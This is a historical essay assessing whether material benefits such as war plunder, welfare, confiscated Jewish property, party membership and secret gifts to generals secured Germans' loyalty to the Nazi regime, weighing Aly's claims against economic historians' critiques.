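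One of the soldiers was Heinrich Böll, who later won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Shortly before a home leave in 1940, he wrote to his family that he had half a suckling pig for them. A passage from Aly's book, reprinted in the Facing History & Ourselves teaching resource *Reaping the Benefits of War*, describes the Bölls as Catholics with little sympathy for Nazism who were "basically satisfied with their lot". They are the kind of people Aly had in mind, content but not convinced by Nazism, though they are only one family.

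The economic historian Johannes Bähr, however, argued in *Die Legende von der "Wohlfühldiktatur"* (2005) that people who were living better than ever would not have needed parcels of groceries from soldiers, and that such frantic buying was typical of an economy of shortage. He was right about living standards. But shortage did not make the parcels less welcome, and a family with no butter was probably more grateful for a pound of it.

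The German state also seized enough food from the occupied Soviet Union in the farming years 1941–42 and 1942–43 to cover the basic needs of 21 million people, according to secret figures from the Reich's statistical office. In May 1941, planners had expected that tens of millions would starve as a result. Two million Soviet prisoners of war died in German army camps between August 1941 and the end of January 1942, mainly because the army barely fed them.

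By the summer of 1942 Germany's grain reserve had fallen from 5.5 million tonnes to 670,000. On 6 August Göring told the men who ran the occupied countries that he didn't care whether the people there collapsed from hunger, as long as no German did. Germany then demanded an extra 100,000 tonnes of wheat and maize from Serbia and raised food deliveries from France by half.

By Aly's account, the families of conscripted men received about 85 percent of the man's last net pay in cash, while British and American families got less than half as much. The army also fed and paid the man himself, and some families had more money than in peacetime. Officials had orders to settle disputed claims in the family's favour, according to a passage of Aly's book quoted on the blog wiser today (2009).

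Spending on family support and child benefit rose by 25 percent in 1939, 28 percent in 1940, 56 percent in 1941 and 96 percent in 1942, a nearly fivefold increase overall. But much of the rise may only reflect how many families had lost a breadwinner, because the army was calling up millions of men in those years.

Wages were officially frozen, but at the end of 1940 the government exempted the extra pay for night, Sunday and holiday work from tax and social insurance contributions. In November 1941 it raised pensions by 15 percent, with three months' back pay, and gave pensioners health insurance. The SD, the SS intelligence service that reported on public opinion, noted great joy among the elderly. But the social historian Rüdiger Hachtmann pointed out in *Öffentlichkeitswirksame Knallfrösche* (2005) that the increase did not even fully reverse the pension cut of December 1933. Both observations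 can be true, since pensioners used to the lower rate would still have been glad of the rise.

Workers, farmers and lower-paid employees paid no direct war taxes until the surrender. Beer and cigarettes became more expensive, though the government set the beer surcharge almost a third lower in Munich and Vienna than in most of the Reich. The better-off paid a 50 percent surcharge on their income tax. Corporation tax rose from 20 percent in 1936 to as much as 55 percent, and at the end of 1942 the state collected a one-off payment of RM 8 billion from house owners.

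### Who paid for the war

Aly's most startling claim was that plunder covered most of the cost of the war. The British economic historian Adam Tooze, who disputed the claim from the start, reports in *Solicitous dictatorship* that Aly had ordinary Germans paying 10 percent, business and the better-off paying 20 percent, and plunder covering the remaining 70 percent. Aly's own figures for the foreign share varied somewhat. In the Spiegel essay he put it at about two thirds, averaged over the war, and in his 2004 summary at 80 percent for 1943.

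He built these figures from the current revenue of the war budget, which is the money the state took in without having to repay it. He separated payments by occupied countries, confiscated foreign property and the yield of foreign labour from German taxes, then divided the taxes according to who had paid them. For 1943 he calculated that German taxes made up a fifth of this revenue, and that the lower-paying four fifths of taxpayers had supplied 13 percent of that fifth, or 2.6 percent of the total.

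This method leaves out loans, although the German state borrowed heavily from its own citizens. Aly calculated the foreign share as F/(F + T), where F is the foreign contribution and T is German taxes. Tooze objects that it should be F/(F + T + L), where L is loans from Germans. An invented war budget of 100 marks shows how much the result changes.

| Source of the money | Marks | Share of the whole budget | Share if loans are left out |
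|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied countries | 28 | 28% | 70% |
| Taxes on business and the better-off | 8 | 8% | 20% |
| Taxes on everyone else | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| Loans from German savers | 60 | 60% | – |

Without the loans, only 40 marks remain, and 28 is 70 percent of 40. Germans then seem to have paid 30 percent of the cost, although they gave up 72 of the 100 marks. These amounts are chosen so that a single budget produces both sides' results. The real accounts were much messier, and the example does not prove that loans explain the entire gap.

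Tooze counts the loans because an army can only use goods that already exist or that somebody is making now. Germany had full employment from the late 1930s, so making more shells meant making fewer shoes. A saver who lent the state 60 marks got a promise of repayment, but he went without shoes just as he would have if he had paid 60 marks in tax. Hitler's finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, made the same point in his memoirs: "The burden cannot be transferred to the future."

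A country gains extra resources by borrowing only if it borrows from outsiders. Aly recognised this for France, whose authorities had to lend Germany money on top of paying the occupation charges. He counted those loans as an immediate burden on the French, but he did not count the German government's borrowing from its own people as an immediate burden on Germans.

Tooze put the foreign share of the war's cost at about 25 percent, and the historian Hein Klemann later calculated 28 percent. The Germans therefore bore 72 to 75 percent of the cost. Tooze adds that no war has ever drawn anything like 70 percent of its resources from outside, and that if conquest paid so well, the international order would be far less stable than it is.

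Aly replied in the newspaper taz that the loans had allowed the regime to "postpone" the "real burden", which it intended to shift onto the peoples it had enslaved. This fails as economics, because a plan to make Ukrainians repay the loans in 1950 would not have increased the supply of shoes in German shops in 1943. But people may resent a loan less than a tax, especially if they expect to win the war and get their money back. If Aly meant this, his percentages describe how heavy the war felt, although he presented them as a measure of who paid for it.

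Such savings could in principle have produced lock-in, since the loans would be worth little if the Reich lost. Aly also took the rapid growth of savings as a sign of trust in the regime. Bähr objected that Germans had hardly anywhere else to put their money, since the state had closed off the markets in shares and property, and that from the end of 1941 it also gave tax breaks for special "iron" savings accounts. People who saved because the shops were empty were not showing trust in the regime.

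The 20 percent that Aly assigned to business and the better-off is also questionable. Aly argued from the rapid growth of business taxes that the regime had redistributed income from rich to poor. Mark Spoerer, a historian of company profits, answered that profits had also soared, largely because of government orders. If a firm's profit rises from RM 100,000 to RM 300,000 and its tax rate from 20 to 40 percent, its tax bill rises sixfold, from RM 20,000 to RM 120,000, but it keeps RM 180,000 instead of RM 80,000. Companies could also shelter profits from tax in hidden reserves. Tooze concludes from Spoerer's work that business gained more from Hitler's rule than the working class did.

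A quarter of the cost of a world war is still a huge sum, and it doesn't include what soldiers looted privately. But this money went to the war effort, so it helped German households only by sparing them sacrifices beyond the large ones they were already making. Germans did not starve as they had in the First World War, though Bähr remarks that their bread was bad and rationed.

### How much Jewish property was worth

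Aly made the theft of Jewish property central to his explanation. He calculated that the "atonement" levy, the flight tax and the state's income from Aryanization supplied about a tenth of the Reich's taxes and levies in the budget year 1938–39. He put the share of Jewish property in the Reich's income from 1939 to 1945 at about 5 percent. According to the review *Hitlers Volksstaat* (2006) in *Holocaust and Genocide Studies*, he thought even 5 percent mattered because every mark of revenue allowed the government to borrow about as much again.

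In *Fiscal Destruction*, the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl (2019) used the yields of the special taxes to estimate how much Jewish wealth there had been to steal. He found that German Jews had owned at least RM 5.5 billion in the mid-1930s, of which about RM 3 billion was land, buildings and equipment. That was about 0.75 percent of Germany's entire stock of such assets, which was worth around RM 400 billion. Jews made up 0.77 percent of the population in 1933. Their share of privately owned capital alone was higher, between roughly 0.9 and 1.6 percent, so they were on average a little richer than other Germans.

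Nazi officials, however, believed that Jews owned up to 20 percent of Germany's wealth, according to Ritschl's column on the same research, also called *Fiscal destruction* (2019). Official statistics made such ideas easier to believe. Exemptions and tax avoidance had reduced the country's taxable wealth on paper to about RM 100 billion, which made any Jewish fortune look like a several times larger share of national wealth than it really was.

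Ritschl concludes that the spoils were far too small to support an economic explanation of the Holocaust. Their size alone doesn't quite prove this, because people act on the gains they expect. Ritschl himself thinks the exaggerated estimates influenced the decision in 1936 to stop subsidising Jewish emigration and turn to expropriation. His argument is stronger for later years. In April 1938 the regime ordered Jews to register their assets, and the registrations showed a net total of about RM 4.5 billion in Germany without Austria. The systematic mass murder began three years later, when officials had this count and far less reason to expect large gains.

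Aly's estimate of a tenth of a year's revenue is compatible with Ritschl's estimate of about 1 percent of the nation's capital. A state that seizes in one year what families have built up over generations collects a lot compared with an ordinary year's taxes, but it can do so only once. Aly's 5 percent for the war years is not directly comparable with Ritschl's estimates, because Aly was counting the property of Jews across Europe.

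Of the RM 4.5 billion registered in 1938, the German state eventually took about RM 2.65 billion. Ritschl is less certain about the rest. He says at one point that buyers must have taken what the owners had not spent or given to poor relief, but in his conclusion he thinks it less likely that private profiteers got much, because the state controlled the process so strictly. The low valuations in Hamburg suggest that buyers got a good deal of it.

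### Work, wages and marriage loans

Before the war, the benefit that mattered to most Germans was work. The unemployed fell from 9.4 percent of the whole population, including children and pensioners, in February 1932 to 2.2 percent by the end of 1936. Historians have long argued over how much of this fall the regime caused, since the world economy was recovering anyway. The regime also changed the rules on who counted as unemployed.

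In *Bombers and Bread*, Chambon (2026) used a confidential list of the air force's suppliers to study how its spending affected unemployment. In 1933 the suppliers had 30 plants, in 18 of Germany's 358 employment districts. These plants predated the Nazi spending, so their locations can't have been a response to it, and Chambon could compare unemployment there and elsewhere as the air force's budget grew. Unemployment fell faster in the districts with plants than elsewhere, and somewhat faster in neighbouring districts too. The aircraft industry grew from 14,811 workers at the end of 1933 to 126,656 four years later, and their average pay rose from RM 1,430 to RM 2,390 a year.

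From this, Chambon estimated that military spending could account for 32 percent of the fall in unemployment from 1932 to 1936. His larger set of estimates implies that RM 1,000 of air force spending per inhabitant reduced the number of unemployed by about 68 per 1,000 people, including the effect on neighbouring districts. At that rate, all military spending from 1933 to 1936, which came to RM 339 per inhabitant, gives a reduction of 23 per 1,000, or 2.3 of the 7.2 percentage points by which unemployment fell.

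Chambon rightly warns that this is only an order of magnitude. His more basic estimates give 0.8 points, or 11 percent of the fall in unemployment. To reach 32 percent, he also has to assume that a mark spent on the army or navy created as many jobs as a mark spent on aircraft. When he reran the comparison with the whole military budget, the effect per mark dropped to about a fifth of its earlier size. That is probably too low, because this comparison allocates all tanks and warships to towns with aircraft plants. When the method is applied to total government spending, it explains more than the entire fall, which can't be right. The study gives good evidence that rearmament created jobs in particular places, but much weaker evidence about its share of the national recovery.

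The jobs were often badly paid. Hachtmann calculated that a bricklayer's hourly wage fell from 146.6 pfennigs in 1929 to 86.3 in 1938, a drop of 41 percent. Even in car and aircraft factories, wages were 10.6 percent lower in 1938 than ten years earlier. Deductions rose from 12.5 percent of gross weekly pay in 1929 to 17.4 percent in 1938, counting compulsory "donations" to winter relief and dues to the German Labour Front, the Nazi organisation that replaced the trade unions. According to official figures, real weekly take-home pay in 1938 was 1.4 percent above its 1929 level. Using officials' private estimates of prices, Hachtmann found that it had fallen by at least 10 percent, although people were working longer hours.

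Other measures look worse still. Bähr cites research by Jörg Baten and Andrea Wagner showing that mortality rose after 1933 and that children's average height declined, largely because the regime restricted food imports. By 1939 rearmament took up almost 20 percent of national output, much of it diverted from housing and consumer goods.

Hachtmann chose 1929 for comparison because it was the last good year before the Depression. A man who had been out of work in 1932 was unlikely to compare his wages with those of 1929. For him, 86 pfennigs an hour in 1938 was a great improvement, whatever bricklayers had earned before the Depression. Germans could therefore feel grateful for the recovery even though wages were poor. Aly's critics sometimes overlook this and treat low wages as decisive evidence against him.

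From June 1933 the state also gave newly married couples interest-free loans of up to RM 1,000, in vouchers for furniture and household goods. It cancelled a quarter of the loan for each child, so a couple with four children owed nothing. At first, the bride had to give up her job. These terms could have encouraged couples to marry and have children, and women to leave work. But many of the couples would have married anyway, and marrying was not a service to the party. The tax reform of 1934 also favoured families, shifting the tax burden from them to single people.

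### What the benefits changed

Most of these benefits were collective, since non-Jewish Germans got their bread ration whether or not they supported Hitler. Collective benefits can at most help explain why so few people protested, not why some joined in the persecution.

In *Stimmungspolitiker in Aktion*, a review of Aly's book, the historian Armin Nolzen (2005) noted that Aly, in his more careful statements, credited the Germans only with a "passive loyalty", sufficient to keep the regime working until the summer of 1944. But Nolzen argued that Aly had not shown even this, because he had studied ministries and tax laws, not the people who received the money, and had inferred their loyalty from the payments. Nolzen called this reasoning circular. He also pointed out that the men who tried to overthrow Hitler came from among the army officers, who were perhaps the most privileged group of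 all and whose generals received large gifts from him.

Nolzen's first objection, that the argument is circular, is stronger than his point about the conspirators. They were a small minority of the officer corps, and the rewards may well have worked on the other officers. The circularity is hard to avoid, because nearly everyone received the benefits and there is no obvious comparison group. People may have kept quiet in 1936 out of gratitude for their jobs, but they could just as easily have been afraid, perhaps because they knew a political prisoner. The Nation's reviewer reckons that German prisons held some 23,000 political prisoners by that year, when the concentration camps held fewer than 5,000.

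A few benefits depended more directly on what people did. The tax relief on night and Sunday pay went only to those who worked those hours, and it probably helped to get more work out of them. Family support depended on a man's military service, but conscripts could not choose whether to serve and could be executed for refusing. The money can't have recruited many soldiers, though it could have kept their wives from complaining.

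Plunder and welfare did not buy the population's loyalty very reliably. Tooze quotes the historian Birthe Kundrus, who studied family support and found that recipients soon regarded it as their due. Neighbours quarrelled over who got what, and families appealed against decisions and wanted things the shops didn't have. Kundrus thinks loyalty came partly from people's feeling that the authorities were looking after them, even while they argued with officials. This seems more plausible than the idea that the payments simply bought loyalty. It also means that the size of the payments is a poor guide to their effect, since a sympathetic official might have achieved as much as a larger payment.

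Disillusion with the regime grew rapidly in 1942 and 1943, and by 1944 the SD's regular reports on morale had become so depressing that the leadership stopped them. Family support and low taxes continued throughout, which suggests that victories had mattered more than welfare. But this is only a rough test, because rations were shrinking and German cities were being bombed, so material conditions were getting worse too.

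The Nation's reviewer proposes another test. Living conditions became much worse after the surrender, yet Germans neither resisted the Allied occupation nor tried seriously to revive Nazism. The reviewer would have expected more resistance if material comfort had been the main source of their loyalty. But the country had just lost a war and was full of foreign troops, and people may accept hardship from an army they cannot fight. The reviewer puts more weight on nationalism and, from 1942 on, the justified fear of the Red Army.

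Aly shows convincingly that the leaders believed benefits kept the population quiet. They repeatedly blocked plans to tax workers or family support, and Walther Funk, the economics minister, complained in April 1943 that Germany had run the war too lavishly and would find it hard to change course. But the same leaders blamed the defeat of 1918 on a Jewish plot at home, and their officials thought Jews owned a fifth of the country, so their beliefs about the population need independent evidence.

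The national totals also do not reflect how unevenly the gains were distributed. If the state had divided its RM 2.65 billion from German Jews equally among some 70 million people, each would have received about RM 38, which was less than an aircraft worker earned in a week in 1937 and too little to buy anyone's silence about a murder. But private gains were very unequal, as the sales of Jewish firms in Hamburg showed. Ritschl's figures show that plundering German Jews could not have made the nation rich, but they do not measure how much a particular gain mattered to the person who got it.

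## Did joining the Nazi Party pay?

Germans did not have to join anything to benefit from the bread ration and the low taxes, but they had to apply for party membership and pay dues. If membership brought someone a better job, that job was a selective reward, one available only to those who joined. Many Germans at the time assumed that newcomers joined for their careers, but this is hard to check because ambitious people tend both to join ruling parties and to get promoted.

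### What a party card could offer

Before January 1933 the party had few public posts to give away. Once Hitler was chancellor, his followers took over the ministries, state governments and town halls. In April 1933 a new civil service law let them dismiss officials they regarded as "non-Aryan" or politically unreliable, and a similar law covered lawyers. Many of these dismissals opened a post for someone else.

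Maurer (2017), in *Voting behavior and public employment in Nazi Germany*, collects examples of how the party used such openings. The regional leadership in Hamburg decided to reserve 90 percent of vacancies for salaried public employees for party members. In Heilbronn, in the south-west, the city administration hired several men purely because they had belonged to the party for years, and it seems to have created one post specially for such a veteran. The party's district leader there told another veteran that his salary did not match his services to the Third Reich and promised, "I will immediately look for a suitable position for you."

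By 1935 people who had joined the party before 1933 held around 20 percent of state and local offices, and 47 percent of city offices. Maurer also cites an estimate by Bajohr that hundreds of thousands of Nazis got lucrative public jobs in the regime's early years, often well beyond their training or ability. The party had only about 850,000 members at the end of 1932. If most of these jobs went to those early members, as the leadership wanted, a large share of them gained financially from joining, even without the money some received from Jewish property.

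Officials already in post had more to fear than to gain from the April law. A party card did not guarantee that a teacher with a Social Democratic past would keep his job, but it was some evidence of the right attitude. The number of civil servants in the party more than quadrupled in 1933. Maurer reports that the political scientist Jürgen Falter suspects many of them of wanting to secure or advance their careers. Officials who joined to win promotion were responding to a reward and those who joined to avoid dismissal to a threat, but their membership cards would not show which motive they had.

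On 1 May 1933 the party stopped admitting most new members, ostensibly to keep out opportunists. Veterans despised the recent arrivals and called them "March Violets". *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich* (Blum and de Bromhead, 2017) reports that the old guard had already resented those who joined after the party's first big election success, in September 1930. The veterans probably also had a material reason to want admissions stopped, since a party card wouldn't help a town hall clerk get promoted ahead of the others if they all had one. The freeze is good evidence that the leaders thought many newcomers had joined for personal gain, but it doesn't show how many really had.

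### Eleven million members

Allied forces captured the party's card indexes in 1945, and the United States National Archives now holds them on microfilm. For decades historians worked from samples of up to about 50,000 cards. In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (2026), Bosshart, Deter and colleagues used an AI model to transcribe each member's name, date of birth, occupation, address and date of entry from all 16.3 million surviving card images, which cover about 11 million members. They then matched the addresses to some 65,000 municipalities and compared the members with the population in the censuses.

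In a hand transcription of 1,000 cards, 92.1 percent of the entries matched the model's. The cards of roughly a million members are lost, and about a quarter of the surviving records have no usable occupation. These gaps have little effect on national totals but could distort the figures for particular places.

People joined the party in two large waves, in 1933 and in 1937, when the party partly lifted its freeze on new members. The first wave began after the election of 5 March, more than a month after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January. By then the police were arresting Communist leaders and it was fairly clear who had won. People who waited that long to join were probably less committed than those who had joined in 1931.

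But the timing fits almost every motive. In the participation condition, the reward for joining and the danger of staying out both rose within a few weeks, while the drawbacks of joining shrank. A careerist had good reason to wait until March 1933, but so did a frightened man, and even a convinced Nazi whose employer would have sacked him for joining a year earlier. The wave of 1937 is even less informative, because anyone who had wanted to join during the previous four years had been forced to wait.

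Surprisingly, about 95 percent of the variation in municipal membership rates was between municipalities in the same county, and 40 percent of municipalities had no entrants. For example, two neighbouring counties might average 3 and 4 percent, while the villages in each ranged from zero to 15 percent.

Many of these places were tiny, so some of the variation in membership rates must be due to chance. In a village of 240 people, each with a 3 percent chance of being a member, the rate would typically differ from 3 percent by about one percentage point. The actual spread in 1933 was about five points, so chance explains little of it. Assigning members to the wrong place may explain more. Many German villages share a name, and it seems unlikely that a party that enrolled about one adult in six had no members in about 26,000 municipalities. Some villages with no recorded members probably had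 members whose cards named a larger place nearby.

Even allowing for such errors, national rewards alone don't easily explain the pattern. The civil service law applied everywhere, so it can help explain why people joined in the spring of 1933, but not why they joined in one village and stayed out in the next. Local circumstances must have mattered. Branch leaders had a lot of discretion over admission. Bosshart and colleagues also found that membership rose by about three percentage points more in places that already had a member before March 1933 than in places with none, and by nearly another point where one of those early members was a teacher.

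### The SS and the ordinary members

As the party grew, its new members became more like the general population, although they were still mostly men. The SS, which started in 1925 as Hitler's bodyguard, stayed distinctive. It required applicants to prove their "racial purity" and physical fitness. Bosshart and colleagues found that SS members were younger than other party members, and unusually many were born between about 1905 and 1912. They were also better educated and more likely to work in academic, legal or medical professions.

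To test whether SS men were also more fanatical, the researchers looked at the portraits attached to some of the cards. Nazi insignia appeared in 39.4 percent of SS members' portraits and 29.5 percent of other members'. This is weak evidence of belief, because SS men owned a uniform with insignia on it and some will simply have worn it to the photographer's. Careerists also had good reason to wear a badge in a picture meant for the party's files. The educational gap may be somewhat overstated too, because many of the names come from promotion records in the SS's official gazette, where officers were probably overrepresented.

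The cards contain very little about what members did for the regime. For indirect evidence, Bosshart and colleagues compared party membership with records of Jewish residents. Municipalities with more party members saw more deportations and more Jewish emigration than others in the same county and year, after accounting for the size of each Jewish community in 1933. The researchers treat the link as suggestive only, since strong local antisemitism could have produced both the members and the persecution. The link with emigration is easier to understand, because hostile neighbours could make life in a small town unbearable for a Jewish family. The Gestapo organised the deportations and did not need a large party branch to carry them out.

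### What early members wrote about themselves

In 1934 the sociologist Theodore Abel collected autobiographical essays from party members through a prize contest that the party helped to run. Bosshart and colleagues used a language model to code 580 of the essays, counting a motive only if the writer explicitly gave it as a reason for joining.

| Reason for joining | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| National renewal and order | 63% |
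| Social belonging | 53% |
| Anti-communism | 49% |
| Economic hardship | 29% |
| Antisemitism | 26% |

The shares add up to 220 percent because the average essay gave 2.2 reasons. The coding left out general statements of ideology and counted antisemitism only when a writer gave it as a reason for joining. Even a full page of abuse against Jews would not count otherwise, so the low figure for antisemitism does not mean that the other three quarters of the writers had nothing against Jews.

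Career is missing from the table because the researchers had no category for it. Economic hardship is not a substitute. The researchers' example of hardship is a man who lost his job after 14 years of unbroken work. Losing the job gave him a grievance against the republic, but it doesn't show that he expected the party to find him another one.

An extra category would probably not have revealed many careerists. The contest mainly attracted committed members who had joined early, when the party had little to offer. The people most likely to have joined for a job were the "March Violets" of spring 1933, and they had good reason not to admit it in a contest run by the party. The essays are useful evidence that early members had mixed motives and that companionship mattered to more than half of them, but they provide almost no evidence about the millions who joined later.

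### Were members promoted, or already on their way up?

To find out whether members gained from joining the party, one needs to know how they were doing before they joined. Blum and de Bromhead found this information in the files of nearly 14,000 soldiers from western Germany, about 10,000 of which were complete enough to measure social mobility. The files list the father's occupation, the occupation the soldier had trained for and the one he practised when the army examined him.

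Blum and de Bromhead ranked occupations from 1 for unskilled labourers to 5 for professionals such as doctors. A factory worker counted as 2, a tailor as 3 and a teacher as 4, so a factory worker's son who became a teacher had risen two ranks. Party members had on average risen further than non-members.

The men joined the party at an average age of 27, and most had already trained for an occupation by then. Any progress they made before joining can't have been a reward for it. In the following invented example, members and non-members have fathers of the same average rank.

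| | Father's occupation | Trained for | Practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Non-members | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Members end up 0.4 of a rung ahead (3.1 against 2.7). But they were already 0.3 ahead by the time they finished training, so that part is a selection effect. They gained only 0.1 more than non-members afterwards:

$$0.4 = \underbrace{(3.0-2.7)}_{\text{selection: }0.3} + \underbrace{(3.1-3.0)-(2.7-2.7)}_{\text{possible reward: }0.1}$$

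Even the 0.1 may overstate the reward, since people who were ambitious at 18 are often still ambitious at 30 and might have kept rising without the party.

Blum and de Bromhead found that party members had risen 0.18 of a rung further than non-members with similar schooling, fathers and other characteristics. When they also accounted for how far each man had risen by the end of his training, the gap shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. For SS members it shrank from 0.24 to 0.06. They concluded that the Nazis had attracted people who were already moving up, and that there was little sign of a direct reward. In a later summary, *Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich* (2019), they report the same for both those who joined in the 1920s and those who joined after 1933.

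The evidence for selection is good, but the evidence against a reward is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The remaining gap of 0.08 is more than two fifths of the original gap. Only about 2 percent of the soldiers belonged to the party, so the estimate is based on roughly 200 men, and its margin of error runs from about −0.02 to 0.18. Membership may therefore have done nothing for these men's careers, or it may have been worth as much as the whole original gap. For members who joined before 1931, whom the party most wanted to reward, the remaining gap was 0.17, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

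The soldiers are also a poor group in which to look for the biggest rewards, because the sample leaves out officers and a party member with a good post was less likely to end up as an ordinary private. Most of the men were still near the start of their careers. A teacher who became head of his school might stay on the same rung, and the files don't record earnings. Blum and de Bromhead acknowledge in an article for The Conversation that members may have received money or other benefits that their data cannot show.

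Researchers could try to separate the effect of party membership from that of ambition by looking at where Nazi-sympathising priests lived. Catholics were generally less likely to join, and a priest who favoured the Nazis might have weakened their reluctance. His politics were presumably unrelated to the ambition of local young men. If more Catholics joined near such priests, and if membership itself advanced careers, Catholics there should on average have risen further than Catholics elsewhere.

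Suppose that 12 in every 100 Catholic men joined near such a priest and 4 in every 100 elsewhere. If membership raised a man by half a rung, Catholic men near the priest would average 0.04 of a rung higher than those elsewhere (0.08 × 0.5). If membership had no effect, the two averages should be the same. This test would avoid comparing ambitious joiners with less ambitious neighbours. But it would have to detect a small difference, and it would fail if these priests lived in unusual places or helped their parishioners' careers in other ways.

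The reasoning also depends on Catholics having been reluctant to join in the first place. Among the soldiers, a Catholic's odds of belonging to the party were only a little over half a Protestant's, but Bosshart and colleagues found no religious gap within counties. The data on soldiers are better evidence on this point because the army recorded their religion, whereas Bosshart and colleagues had to guess it from members' first names and the number of Protestant and Catholic churches nearby.

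### Public jobs in cities that had voted Nazi

Maurer studied rewards across cities instead of individuals. He used the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 to test whether the number of public employees in 246 German cities changed differently where the Nazis had done well in the March 1933 election. A simple comparison shows practically no relationship, but Maurer distrusts it because the Depression influenced how people voted and also led cities to create emergency jobs that they no longer needed once the economy recovered.

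Maurer therefore used the 1912 election results of the Economic Association, a small alliance that included two openly antisemitic parties and appealed to the same kind of voter as the Nazis later did. The Depression could not have caused its vote. For each extra percentage point the alliance had won in a city in 1912, the Nazis won about 0.35 points more there in 1933. Maurer used only the part of the Nazi vote predicted by the 1912 results and found that each extra point was associated with about 2.5 percent more public employment. A city with 2,000 public employees would have had about 250 more if its Nazi vote had been five points higher.

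This was a relative gain, since the number of public employees in these cities fell between 1933 and 1939, but fell less where the Nazis had been strong. Two checks support Maurer's interpretation. Cities that had voted for the Economic Association did not already have faster growth in public employment between 1925 and 1933, and after 1933 there was no comparable effect in the metal industry, which the government did not directly control.

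However, the result depends heavily on four cities where the Economic Association won more than 20 percent of the vote. It won no votes in 191 of the 246 cities. Public employment here also includes teachers, clergy and entertainers, although most of the effect seems to have come from administration and the armed forces. Coburg, a Bavarian town where the Nazis won 55.8 percent in 1933, got several new barracks in 1934. The barracks may have been a reward to the town, but many of the officers and sergeants who worked there must have come from elsewhere.

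Officials also could not reward individuals for their votes, because the ballot was secret. More public jobs in a city also benefited others who lived there, including shopkeepers who had voted against Hitler. To show that people gained from joining the party, we would need to know who got the jobs, but the censuses do not record party membership.

Maurer's findings are compatible with those from the soldiers' study. If a city had 1,000 party members and the mayor gave 50 veterans among them posts two rungs above their old jobs, the public payroll would grow noticeably and everyone would know somebody who had benefited from the party. Yet the average member would have risen by only 0.1 of a rung, which is well within the soldiers' study's margin of error. The evidence suggests that a minority of members, most of them veterans, probably benefited greatly, while membership did little for the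 occupational rank of the rest.

### Joining in the hope of a job, or so as not to stand out

Many people may still have joined for their careers. In April 1933 a clerk could see party men moving into good posts, and he could not know that the party would treat him as a latecomer. Maurer cites research by Ferguson and Voth showing that between January and March 1933 the shares of firms with Nazi connections did 5 to 8 percent better than those of other firms. Investors evidently also expected such connections to pay, even though the regime had not yet had time to do much for anyone.

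Bosshart and colleagues put more weight on conformity. In Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026), Bosshart argues that people adjust to whichever order they expect to last, because "there's a cost of not being aligned." His co-author Matthias Weigand compares the process to a riot, in which a radical throws the first stone but the last person to throw one may not be a radical.

Suppose five clerks work in a village office. One joins the party whatever the others do, the second joins once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so within weeks all five are members. In the next village, the clerks are identical except that the second waits until two colleagues have joined, so only the first becomes a member. This small difference changes the outcome even though the national rewards and threats are the same in both villages. It would explain both the sudden waves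 of joining and the contrasts between neighbouring villages.

Some evidence suggests that membership spread through social ties. Bosshart and colleagues found that after one person in a municipality, workplace or family joined, others in the same group tended to follow, and that this tendency was strongest in the first five years. But they had to treat people with the same surname in one municipality as a family, and they could study only people who eventually joined, which leaves out relatives who never did. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, in *Bowling for Fascism* (2013), studied the years before the Nazis took power and found faster entry in towns with more clubs, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' associations. Where the density of clubs was one standard deviation higher, entry was at least a third faster. The party had few public jobs to offer in those years, so social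 ties could evidently spread membership without that incentive.

People could conform for different reasons, though. The second clerk in the village may have followed the first into the party because he enjoyed his company or had come to agree with him. He may equally have worried that the first clerk would be promoted ahead of him, or that he would now look like an opponent if he stayed out. The last two motives are a reward and a threat, and both would produce the same wave of new members.

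Historians could use the freeze to test the career motive by comparing teachers who got into the party in April 1933 with similar teachers who applied a few weeks too late and had to wait until 1937. If membership helped careers, those who got in early should have advanced further during those four years. Some party cards show the date of application as well as the date of entry, but historians would also need the teachers' personnel files. Bosshart and colleagues list the career effects of membership among the questions they have not yet studied.

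## Secret payments to generals and head money for arresting Jews

Party members could only hope to profit from membership, but Hitler's field marshals received a secret payment every month. In 1943 the German police in the occupied Netherlands offered Dutch bounty hunters a fixed sum for every Jew they caught. Records of both schemes survive, so historians know roughly who received the money and how much, but they know much less about whether the recipients would have behaved differently without it.

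### The fund in the Reich Chancellery

When Hitler took over the presidency in 1934, he inherited an annual budget of RM 150,000 for relieving individual hardship, which grew to RM 40 million by 1944. Scheben's review *Hitler's Willing Carpetbaggers* (2000) takes these figures from *Dienen und Verdienen* ("Serving and earning") by Gerd Ueberschär and Winfried Vogel. Before 1933, parliament had checked such spending and the finance minister had countersigned it. The Nazis abolished both controls, so Hitler could give the money to anyone he liked. Hans-Heinrich Lammers, head of the Reich Chancellery (Hitler's office as head of government), handled the payments.

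The gifts followed no obvious system. In the catalogue of Chancellery files at the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive, *Gewährung von Dotationen und anderen Zuwendungen durch den Reichskanzler* has entries for 1941 and 1942 on Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the minister Wilhelm Frick and a painting for Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch. It also covers a bust of Hitler for Mussolini and a family that had had five children in sixteen months. A later volume includes a moorland landscape for Lammers himself and a widow's pension. An old Nazi street fighter might get a few hundred marks a year added to his pension, while the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, secured at least a million marks within two weeks of his fiftieth birthday.

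Ministers and senior civil servants began to receive monthly payments in April 1936, and the heads of the armed services in 1938, when Hitler gave them ministerial status. After mid-1940 almost all the most senior officers benefited in some way. The money was tax-free and was officially compensation for expenses.

| Rank | Salary per year (RM) | Secret supplement per year (RM) |
|---|---|---|
| Field marshal | 26,000 | 48,000 |
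| Colonel general | 24,000 | 24,000 |

A first lieutenant took home RM 230 a month. Infantrymen who cleared mines got an extra mark a day.

Selected officers also received a cheque, usually for RM 250,000, on their sixtieth or sixty-fifth birthday. That was more than nine years' salary for a field marshal and about ninety years' take-home pay for the lieutenant. Wartime tax on such transfers could reach 65 percent, but Hitler's gifts were exempt. At that rate, a taxed gift would have had to be about RM 714,000 to leave the recipient with RM 250,000.

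Land was the most valuable gift. Hitler wanted to create a new Nazi nobility of landowners, and some officers were skilled at getting more than he offered. Wilhelm Keitel, who headed the armed forces high command, received RM 250,000 to buy forest and ended up with land worth three times as much because the authorities had undervalued it.

### Secrecy and the threat of losing the money

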